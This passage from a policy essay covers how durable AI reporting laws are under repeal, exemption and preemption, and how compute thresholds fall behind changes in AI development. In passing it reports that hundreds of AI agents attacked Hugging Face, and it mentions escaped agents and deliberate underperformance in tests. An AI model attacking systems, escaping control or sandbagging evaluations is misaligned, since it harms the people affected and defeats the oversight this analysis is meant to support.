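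A rule can also fail without a change of government. In March 2026 the Trump administration withdrew its own planned chip-export rule, and a former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration (Freifeld 2026).

Dedicated funding protects an office only if its head is willing to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, so Congress doesn't have to approve it each year. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined the next payment.

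### Two statutes that agencies could empty

The Corporate Transparency Act looked secure by this ranking. Congress passed it in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding Trump's veto. The act required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, to make it harder for criminals to hide behind anonymous firms. Reporting began in January 2024, and the Treasury expected it to cover more than 30 million companies.

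In March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the duty against American companies. Later that month it issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States, which took effect before the public could comment. Only some foreign companies still had to report, well under 1% of the companies originally covered. A federal appeals court upheld the act as constitutional in December 2025, but this did not restore the duty, because the exemption didn't depend on the act being invalid.

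The Treasury could do this because Congress had let it exempt more types of company if it found that their reports would not be useful enough. The ranking therefore needs correcting, because a reporting duty set by statute is no more secure than an agency rule if the statute lets the agency exempt almost everyone.

Federal greenhouse gas reporting had a weaker basis. In a 2007 spending law, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a reporting rule but left most of the details to the agency. About 8,000 facilities and suppliers now report under that rule, and the data go back to 2010. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the reporting requirement for most industries and suspending it for much of the oil and gas industry until 2034.

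The EPA treated oil and gas differently because Congress had passed a separate law charging that industry for excess methane, based on the reported figures, and had then postponed the charge until 2034. For most other industries, the EPA argued that no statute required it to keep collecting the data. The existing rule applies until a final rule replaces it. The proposal is still a warning to designers of AI reporting, because 15 years of useful records had not given the programme a secure legal basis, and the part that Congress had tied to another law was the hardest for the EPA to abandon.

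California's SB 53 does better on this test. The main duties are in the statute, and the Office of Emergency Services can't exempt developers by regulation. The Attorney General, who enforces the act, is elected separately from the governor, so a new governor can't simply order an end to enforcement. The governor could still understaff the office that receives the reports.

An agency still needs some power to update definitions, but the Treasury's exemption shows how far an agency can take that power. Legislators could let the agency add events or adjust technical measures, but require a legislative vote before it exempts a whole class of developers or removes a type of report.

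### The fight over state laws

State laws on AI can survive a new president, but Congress can override them. This power, called preemption, comes from the Constitution's rule that federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In 2025 the Republican majority's main budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

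Trump then tried to do some of this by executive order in December 2025. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It also threatened to withhold federal money from states with such laws. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* puts the amount at about $21 billion.

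A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade judges. It could argue that a state law unduly restricts trade between states, a ground on which courts have sometimes struck down health and safety laws. Morrison Foerster (2025) considered it uncertain how many state AI laws the government could overturn this way. State officials from both parties objected to the order, including California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican governor.

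The order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws (White House, 2025). Such a standard would have replaced state statutes with an agency rule, which a later commission could repeal. The FCC's authority to set one was also doubtful. According to Morrison Foerster, its chairman had suggested relying on a section of the Communications Act that limits state and local laws, but that section protects telecommunications services, and training an AI model isn't obviously one.

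States continued to legislate despite the order. New York completed its amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois later approved its own law. In June the debate returned to Congress with a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, including Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

The draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but only for three years. It would have left state laws on how people use AI in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Large developers would have had similar duties under federal law, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could still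 have enforced those duties.

For companies, this would have meant one set of rules instead of three. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. The time limit partly addresses this, since states could regulate again after three years. But an office with nothing to do for three years may lose its staff, and companies would probably ask Congress to extend the preemption before it ended.

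By December the main proposals had moved towards Carson's position. None of the three late-2026 federal bills described earlier, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

A simple calculation shows what preemption does to durability. Suppose that the reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU each have a 20% chance of disappearing over the next ten years, and that these chances are independent:

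0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

If one federal law replaces the three state laws and has the same 20% chance of repeal, the chance of losing everything is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

The risk is 25 times higher. The real chances aren't independent, because the same companies lobby in all four places and one federal preemption law could remove three systems at once. Reports filed in Brussels also don't automatically reach Washington. Still, a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves state laws in place would be safer than one that replaces them, though companies would have to deal with more agencies.

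### What makes a system last

Companies will defend a system they use. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about hacking threats. In November 2026 banks, utilities and other industries were lobbying Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Under Biden's AI order, companies supplied information but had no right to receive any. If an AI agency warned developers about newly discovered ways around safeguards, or told cloud firms how to recognise an escaped agent, some of those companies might object when a new government tried to close the agency.

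Despite industry support, the cybersecurity law could still lapse because it has an expiry date. Congress has extended it temporarily several times, most recently to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Roll Call attributes the failure to pass a long renewal partly to political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. By preventing a vote, opponents of one agency can therefore endanger a law that many industries want.

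A fixed review date would avoid this. The law could require a public review every three years of what companies filed, what filing cost them and which decisions the reports informed, but the law would stay in force unless the legislature voted to change it. Opponents would get a regular chance to make their case but could not end the law by delaying a vote.

Sponsors from both parties make it less likely that a new majority will treat the system as its predecessor's project. The June draft had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, and a Republican, Sarah Lightner, introduced Michigan's bill on safety frameworks and audits. But bipartisan support can fade over several elections, and it didn't protect the Corporate Transparency Act, which had enough votes in both parties to override a veto. A law that starts with bipartisan support therefore still needs a narrow exemption clause.

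### Whether a reporting duty should be easy to repeal

Some people would consider this protection a mistake. If voters elect a government because it promises fewer regulations, it should be able to keep that promise. Entrenching a reporting duty is also unwise while nobody knows which facts will matter. The SEC has spent years revising a form whose usefulness its chairman questions, and an AI agency could easily collect worthless documents for just as long. Supporters of visibility infrastructure say it leaves later choices open, but that claim is less convincing if a government can't end it.

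It is also hard to call it unfair that Trump removed the duty without a vote in Congress, because Biden had imposed it without one, under a law meant for military supply. Supporters who want the next scheme to be better protected from repeal should accept that it must also be harder to enact.

These are good reasons to let a legislature repeal the duty by an ordinary vote. They are much weaker reasons to let an agency nullify it through exemptions, or to let it expire because Congress missed a deadline, since neither requires anyone to defend the decision. After a repeal, a new government can restore the reporting duty within months, but it will have no reports from the years in between. A repeal law could limit this gap by requiring companies to keep their test results and incident logs for five years, so that a later government could still ask for them.

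## Keeping the system current as AI development changes

A reporting law can stop covering the models that matter even if no later government repeals it. Most current rules assume that a model gets its abilities from one large training run, that only a few companies carry out such runs, on clusters officials could find, and that the model matters mainly once the public can use it. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that these assumptions made sense when a few laboratories defined the frontier with a few very long computations. They fit less well with how companies now build and use models.

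### More computing per answer

A model can often do better on a question if it does more work while answering. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, which might have taken 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a short answer of 1,000 tokens takes:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations

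If a user pays for 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the answer takes:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

A model can use 10,000 times as much computing for one answer as for another, but its training compute is the same. Ansari notes that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's order counts inference, the computing a finished model uses when it runs. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model does enough extra work at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the British institute's warning about low-budget hacking tests is consistent with the idea.

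A developer can't know before release how much computing its customers will use for each answer, so it is hard to count inference computing toward a threshold. Developers could instead report how much computing their tests used. Officials could then judge whether an attacker who could pay for more might get further than the testers did.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Companies also use more computing for reinforcement learning after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. Epoch's May 2026 count of models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP included GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. If Epoch's estimates are right, OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer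 because of GPT-4.5, but its safety framework would not have to cover GPT-5. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, so this gap may have been temporary.

The total also depends on what a developer counts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, learned by playing against itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that the system used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each practice move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of these operations. The study recommends counting both.

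Some later training uses so little compute that officials would probably miss it whichever way they counted. One step that taught the open model Tülu 405B to give more useful answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor techniques out of the count if together they use less than 20% of the total. They admit that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, including some that matter for safety.

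### Distillation into smaller models

Distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability with far less training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the smaller model would need 6 × 10²⁴, below both the American and the European threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count the compute that went into the larger model.

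California's incident reporting has the same gap. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it. If a distilled model escaped and injured someone, its developer could legally choose not to report it.

The gap is wider for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so few companies would reach that threshold.

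### How quickly 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵

Even without distillation, better algorithms and data reduce the computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, is that this requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. An older estimate for 2012 to 2023 was threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and predicted a fall of about twentyfold for the following year.

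Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ operations in December 2026. The time until it needs only 10²⁵ is:

years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly reduction)

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 3.3 years | Spring 2030 |
| Older estimate | 3 times | 2.1 years | January 2029 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1 year | December 2027 |
| MIRI, prediction | 20 times | 9 months | September 2027 |
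| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 7 months | July 2027 |

After these dates, a developer could build a model with that capability without crossing the EU's main threshold. A cluster registry would also stop covering such developers. If the original run takes 100,000 H100 chips a month, then at Epoch's best guess 1,000 chips could reach the same capability in a month by the end of 2028. The abandoned Commerce proposal would have required registration only for clusters at least 100 times that size. Barnett warns that compute thresholds would become unworkable if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

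The dates are rough because the estimates rest on few models and doubtful statistical assumptions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of one common method would give an improvement of about 244 million times (5¹²) a year. Smaller developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more at larger scales. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the paper's experiments were tiny by current standards and left out better data and later training.

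None of these figures is the price of using a model, which a company can halve to win customers even if no one has found a cheaper way to train. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the efficiency gains behind falling prices, but these are gains in answering questions, not in training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates look almost identical, although one of them comes from the prices of using models.

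### Training at several sites

In ordinary pre-training, chips exchange updates constantly, so they need very fast connections. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges, which makes it easier to spread over distant sites. A developer could use four sites with 25,000 H100s each. Each site would have a quarter of the capacity needed to fall under the Commerce proposal, and the links between them could be slower than the 300 gigabits a second it specified. The compute threshold would still work, because the developer has to count the whole run across all sites, but officials would find it harder to use the registry to catch a dishonest total.

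### Models that stay in-house

Duties that begin at release don't cover a model that its developer hasn't released, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only speeds up its developer's own research might not meet either condition. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply in practice.

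Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify officials when they commit chips to a training run, shortly before it starts. This would partly address the lack of visibility into unreleased models, because developers would give notice even if they hadn't decided whether to release the model. SB 53's internal-use summaries also help, but only large developers have to send them.

### Many agents together

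A group of agents can divide up a task, share what they learn and try many approaches at once. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack. A test of one agent might have shown that it could hack, but not what hundreds would do with a shared message board. In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that developers would rely less on elaborate prompts and increasingly train agents to cooperate.

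Training compute is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or a million. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of models that work together, because they think such combinations rarely gain new abilities. That is reasonable for a service that sends each question to the most suitable of several models, but less convincing for agents that divide the steps of a computer break-in among themselves.

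A cluster registry can at least suggest how many agents a company could run. If 100,000 H100s work at 10% of their maximum speed, they perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second. For the model with 100 billion active parameters:

10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁷ tokens a second

At 50 tokens a second each, that is a million agents.

| Change | What works less well | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per answer | Compute thresholds; low-budget tests | Incident reports; tests with realistic budgets |
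| Longer reinforcement learning | Thresholds, if developers leave out practice attempts | Cluster registries; reports on the whole company |
| Distillation | Thresholds; California's incident duty | Tests of released models |
| Cheaper training | Thresholds; cluster registries | Tests of released models |
| Several sites | Cluster registries | Thresholds, if the developer is honest |
| In-house use | Reports and tests tied to release | Notices before training; internal-use summaries |
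| Many agents | Thresholds; tests of a single agent | Incident reports; cluster registries, as a rough limit |

### The argument over compute thresholds

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that governments were wrong to rely on compute thresholds, because small models often outperform larger ones, neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific basis, and a fixed number soon goes out of date. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends training compute as currently the best measure for picking out models that deserve closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts compute for that purpose, but says it tracks risk too poorly to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead.

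Hooker's objections matter less for a reporting duty than for a licence. If a threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork. But if the threshold leaves out a dangerous model, officials may never hear of it.

Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, answered Hooker in 2025. They mainly argued that the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate one that falls below it. That argument doesn't apply in California, where officials have no such power. They also conceded that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They would use thresholds only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would include too many older models.

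The current threshold could create more work than the Commission can handle. The study's forecasts for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is more than one person per model at the low end of the forecast, but about 56 models per person at the high end.

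Critics on the business side worry more about how thresholds affect competition. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) wrote a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft. Its summary, *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, warns that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models.

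Nobody has a finished replacement for compute as a first filter. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none would be adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual questions would also intrude on users far more than requiring notice of a training run. For now, compute is still a useful filter, provided that officials have other ways to find what it misses.

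### Ways to update the rules

Before changing a threshold, officials have to decide what it is for. If they want to see new capabilities first, they should raise it as the largest training runs grow. Those runs grow about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If they want to find everyone who can build a model with a known dangerous capability, they should lower it as training gets cheaper, but the number of companies covered will soon become unmanageable. A reporting system can use a threshold for the first purpose and leave the second mostly to tests of released models.

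Definitions can be changed fastest when the law lets an agency change them. In 2025 the European Commission's draft guidelines suggested a threshold of 10²² for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version, published less than three months after consultation began, used 10²³. The Commission has been slower to change the more important threshold of 10²⁵, although the AI Act requires it to adjust the figure when technology makes this necessary. By April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the July 2026 amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in force. The threshold is still 10²⁵.

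*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) urged policymakers to provide ways to update thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measures themselves. California's SB 53 later required the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. If the legislature accepted the first recommendations during 2027, they would normally take effect in January 2028. Epoch's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen tenfold by then.

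Erben and colleagues prefer reviews twice a year, with a specialist office watching developments in between. They also consider an automatic threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. It would adjust without a vote, but if the largest run grew from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would rise from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ while dangerous capabilities were becoming cheaper. A leading company could also change its rivals' duties by choosing what to disclose about its own run.

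Company-based coverage needs fewer updates, because a company that spends heavily on research stays covered however it trains its models. But it does not cover a newcomer that copies a model at low cost, or a small firm that modifies a downloaded model.

Capability criteria can cover those cases. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10²⁴ operations. Officials would first have to show that a specialised model counts as general-purpose. A developer can also make a model deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging). Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, so that officials would not have to test every model.

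If a whole law has an expiry date, the reporting duty can lapse by accident, so it would be safer to let only the threshold expire. For example, a law could set the threshold at 10²⁶ until the end of 2028 and lower it to 3 × 10²⁵ after that, unless the agency completed a public review and chose another figure within limits set by the legislature. If officials did nothing, the law would cover more models, and companies that wanted to avoid this would have a reason to press for the review.

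## Is it worth building whatever the arrival date?

Supporters of visibility infrastructure think governments should build it whether AI that can transform the economy or overturn security arrives next year or in the 2040s. But a new system could easily come too late if such AI arrives early, or be out of date if it arrives late. Cybersecurity officials have spent more than four years on a reporting rule, and compute thresholds may need changing every year or two.

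The claim is that the infrastructure is robust, meaning that its expected benefit exceeds its cost whether arrival comes early, in the middle or late. This is stricter than saying it is worth building on average, because a project's cost can exceed its benefit in two of those cases and the project can still be worthwhile on average if it does well enough in the third. The claim doesn't imply that the infrastructure is the best policy, since it only has to be better than doing nothing.

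### The reasoning behind the claim

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. For example, a city might buy a strip of land for a railway it may never build, then lay track if the population grows or sell the land if it doesn't. Buying early makes sense if the city expects to learn something important before it decides, and if the land would be gone or much more expensive by then. AI policy seems to meet both conditions, because officials will know more in two years but won't be able to go back and collect the measurements they missed. However, the option has value only if the government might act.

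In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology. Early on, a society can easily change the technology's course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Whittlestone and Clark cite Collingridge in their 2021 case for monitoring. Monitoring eases the first half of the Collingridge dilemma because officials get the facts sooner, but it eases the second half only if officials also have the power to act on those facts.

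Robust decision-making is a planning method for people who can't agree on the odds. Planners test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in all of them, instead of choosing the best policy for the most likely future. Water agencies use it to plan for decades of uncertain rainfall. It suits AI policy because forecasters disagree by decades about arrival dates, but it gives little weight to how likely each future is. Someone who is 95% sure that arrival is far off may reasonably refuse to pay for a policy designed to cover the other 5%.

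### When forecasters expect transformative AI

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

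Several other forecasts point to the next few years:

- Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if development doesn't slow down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
- Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported.
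- The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.
- The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, explains.

Some of these dates could slip because of decisions the companies make. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), in late November Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns, and OpenAI also called for a slower pace but gave no specifics.

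Other forecasters expect a much later arrival. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039:

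0.80 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039

The survey set a high bar by requiring a commercial system to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades because businesses and institutions adapt slowly. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says this view holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

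The late forecasts deserve somewhat less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that both experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had expected too little, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The panel's experts showed the same tendency. They expected models to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. However, success on software tasks doesn't show that the wider economy will change as quickly.

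### What the infrastructure would be worth

The value of building the infrastructure now can be written as:

value = P(working by arrival) × P(still fits the technology) × P(acted on) × benefit of earlier action − cost

P means probability, and each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Arrival comes after one, four or 15 years. The system takes two years to build and stays useful for five years after that. The two-year build time is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which discusses a proposed agreement between the United States and China, estimates that it would take one to two years to get data-centre monitoring technology ready.

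All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose acting earlier would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by ten percentage points, an expected benefit of $10 billion. Suppose also that the system costs $100 million a year, enough to cover a testing body of the size the Institute for Progress wants, the offices that receive reports, and the companies' paperwork. Finally, assume officials act on what they learn 30% of the time. That may be too high, since no public record shows a California official using an AI report in a decision.

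| Arrival | Working | Still fits | Acted on | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0.95 | 0.3 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 4 years | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $1,920 million | $400 million | +$1,520 million |
| 15 years | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.3 | $105 million | $700 million | −$595 million |

In the one-year case, the government has half a system at arrival, and nothing else matters. In the four-year case, the willingness to act matters most. Doubling it to 60% would add $1,920 million, while making the other two factors certain would add only $1,080 million. But the project would still break even if officials acted just 6% of the time:

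400 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 × 10,000) ≈ 0.06

In the 15-year case, the government stops maintaining the system after year seven. The duties have a 70% chance of not being repealed, but by the arrival date they cover the wrong models.

So a system that a government builds once and then neglects isn't robust to the arrival date, but it can still be worth building on average. If the three arrival dates have chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, the average value is about $400 million, all of it from the middle date.

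Two additions change the result. For $20 million, the government can set up interim measures within months, such as voluntary tests and incident reports through an existing portal. They have a 60% chance of working within the year, but officials act on them only 20% of the time, and they bring only a quarter of the full benefit. The government also keeps the system up to date every year until arrival, at the same $100 million a year. Because it doesn't know which future it is in, it pays for both additions in every case:

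| Arrival | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 2,500 − 120 | +$150 million |
| 4 years | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 10,000 − 420 | +$1,500 million |
| 15 years | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 10,000 − 1,520 | +$160 million |

All three values are now positive, but the last one depends on counting a dollar in 15 years as worth the same as a dollar today. Economists usually count it as worth less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the late benefit falls from $1,680 million to $1,078 million and the cost from $1,520 million to $1,213 million, which leaves a loss of $135 million. To avoid that loss, the government should be ready to cut spending to $60 million a year if arrival still looks distant after five years, and to expand again when the evidence changes. If it expanded in time, the discounted result would be a gain of $159 million.

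### Too late or out of date

Someone who accepts the shortest timelines can object that even the interim measures are a distraction. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that the industry urgently needs to pause or slow down, and that an international agreement should ideally follow. If they are right, a senator with a year to work on AI might do more good by pressing for a pause than by designing reporting requirements.

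A pause and visibility infrastructure depend on each other, though. Under the agreement Astral Codex Ten describes, auditors would check the monitoring equipment in data centres and track new chips from the factories. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit, and China would get the same assurance. Without these checks, neither country would have much reason to keep to a pause. A pause would also delay arrival, which would leave time to build the infrastructure. Some of it already exists, since California receives reports and the European Commission can demand access to models.

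If arrival is far off, the infrastructure could still be useful before then, a benefit the formula leaves out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert sees a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. At a constant annual risk, the experts' figure works out to about 4% a year, or roughly 40% over the 13 years between the end of the build and a late arrival.

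The value of preventing such events depends heavily on their size. The 15-year case with yearly updates gave a 16.8% chance that the system works, still fits and leads to action. If early action then prevents one disaster in ten, the extra benefit is:

0.4 × 0.168 × 0.1 × $100 billion ≈ $670 million for a $100 billion disaster

0.4 × 0.168 × 0.1 × $650 million ≈ $4 million for 50 deaths, at $13 million a life

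The larger figure would settle the late case in favour of building, and the smaller one would barely matter.

### Taking the place of binding rules

Many AI safety groups worry that politicians will pass a reporting law and consider the problem solved. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, which they wanted the government to set rather than the companies. But their complaint was mainly about voluntary transparency, and they also asked for compulsory independent evaluations, which are part of the infrastructure. They do not object to collecting information, but they think it is not enough on its own.

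The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn shows how a law could stop there. According to Hashim, outside evaluators would assess companies' models and practices, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm that blocking it might do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

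The draft would also override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim feared passing it would use up a rare period of political interest in AI. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

Most of this displacement comes from preemption and the ban on setting standards, and a reporting law needs neither. Politicians could still lose interest after passing a simple reporting law, and that loss can be large enough to matter. Suppose binding standards would be worth $5 billion. In the four-year case, the reporting system with interim measures is worth $1.5 billion, so passing it first is a mistake if it lowers the chance of getting standards by more than 30 percentage points:

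$1.5 billion ÷ $5 billion = 0.30

The record since 2025 doesn't suggest a fall that large. California passed SB 53 only after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill, so the reporting law didn't displace that one. Illinois then added a compulsory audit, and by December 2026 Congress had three proposals that would let the government block models. The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI also kept pushing for action, calling the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) and saying the question of how to protect the public had become more urgent. But without any reporting laws, those incidents might have produced the same bills, or perhaps stronger ones.

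### Leading to heavier regulation

Opponents of regulation fear that a reporting duty will be the first of many. Londono of the Cato Institute argues in the *Washington Examiner* that if the Trump administration abandons its light-touch approach now, it will probably impose even harsher rules when more powerful models arrive. Londono also warns that rigid rules could smother the technology before anyone fully understands its benefits.

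Supporters can't call the infrastructure neutral, because they have often promised it would help governments regulate. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that it would speed up regulation, though they also hoped it would let governments intervene earlier and with a lighter touch. Belfield expects that compulsory pre-training notices will eventually lead to licences. The first totals from the Toxics Release Inventory likewise strengthened the case for new controls on air pollution.

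Reporting doesn't always lead to more rules, though. American regulators, for example, have proposed excusing many smaller advisers from filing Form PF. Evidence that a risk is small can also help companies argue against a rule. The chemical figures led to controls partly because they were much worse than expected, and a critic of regulation should want a government to respond to figures like that.

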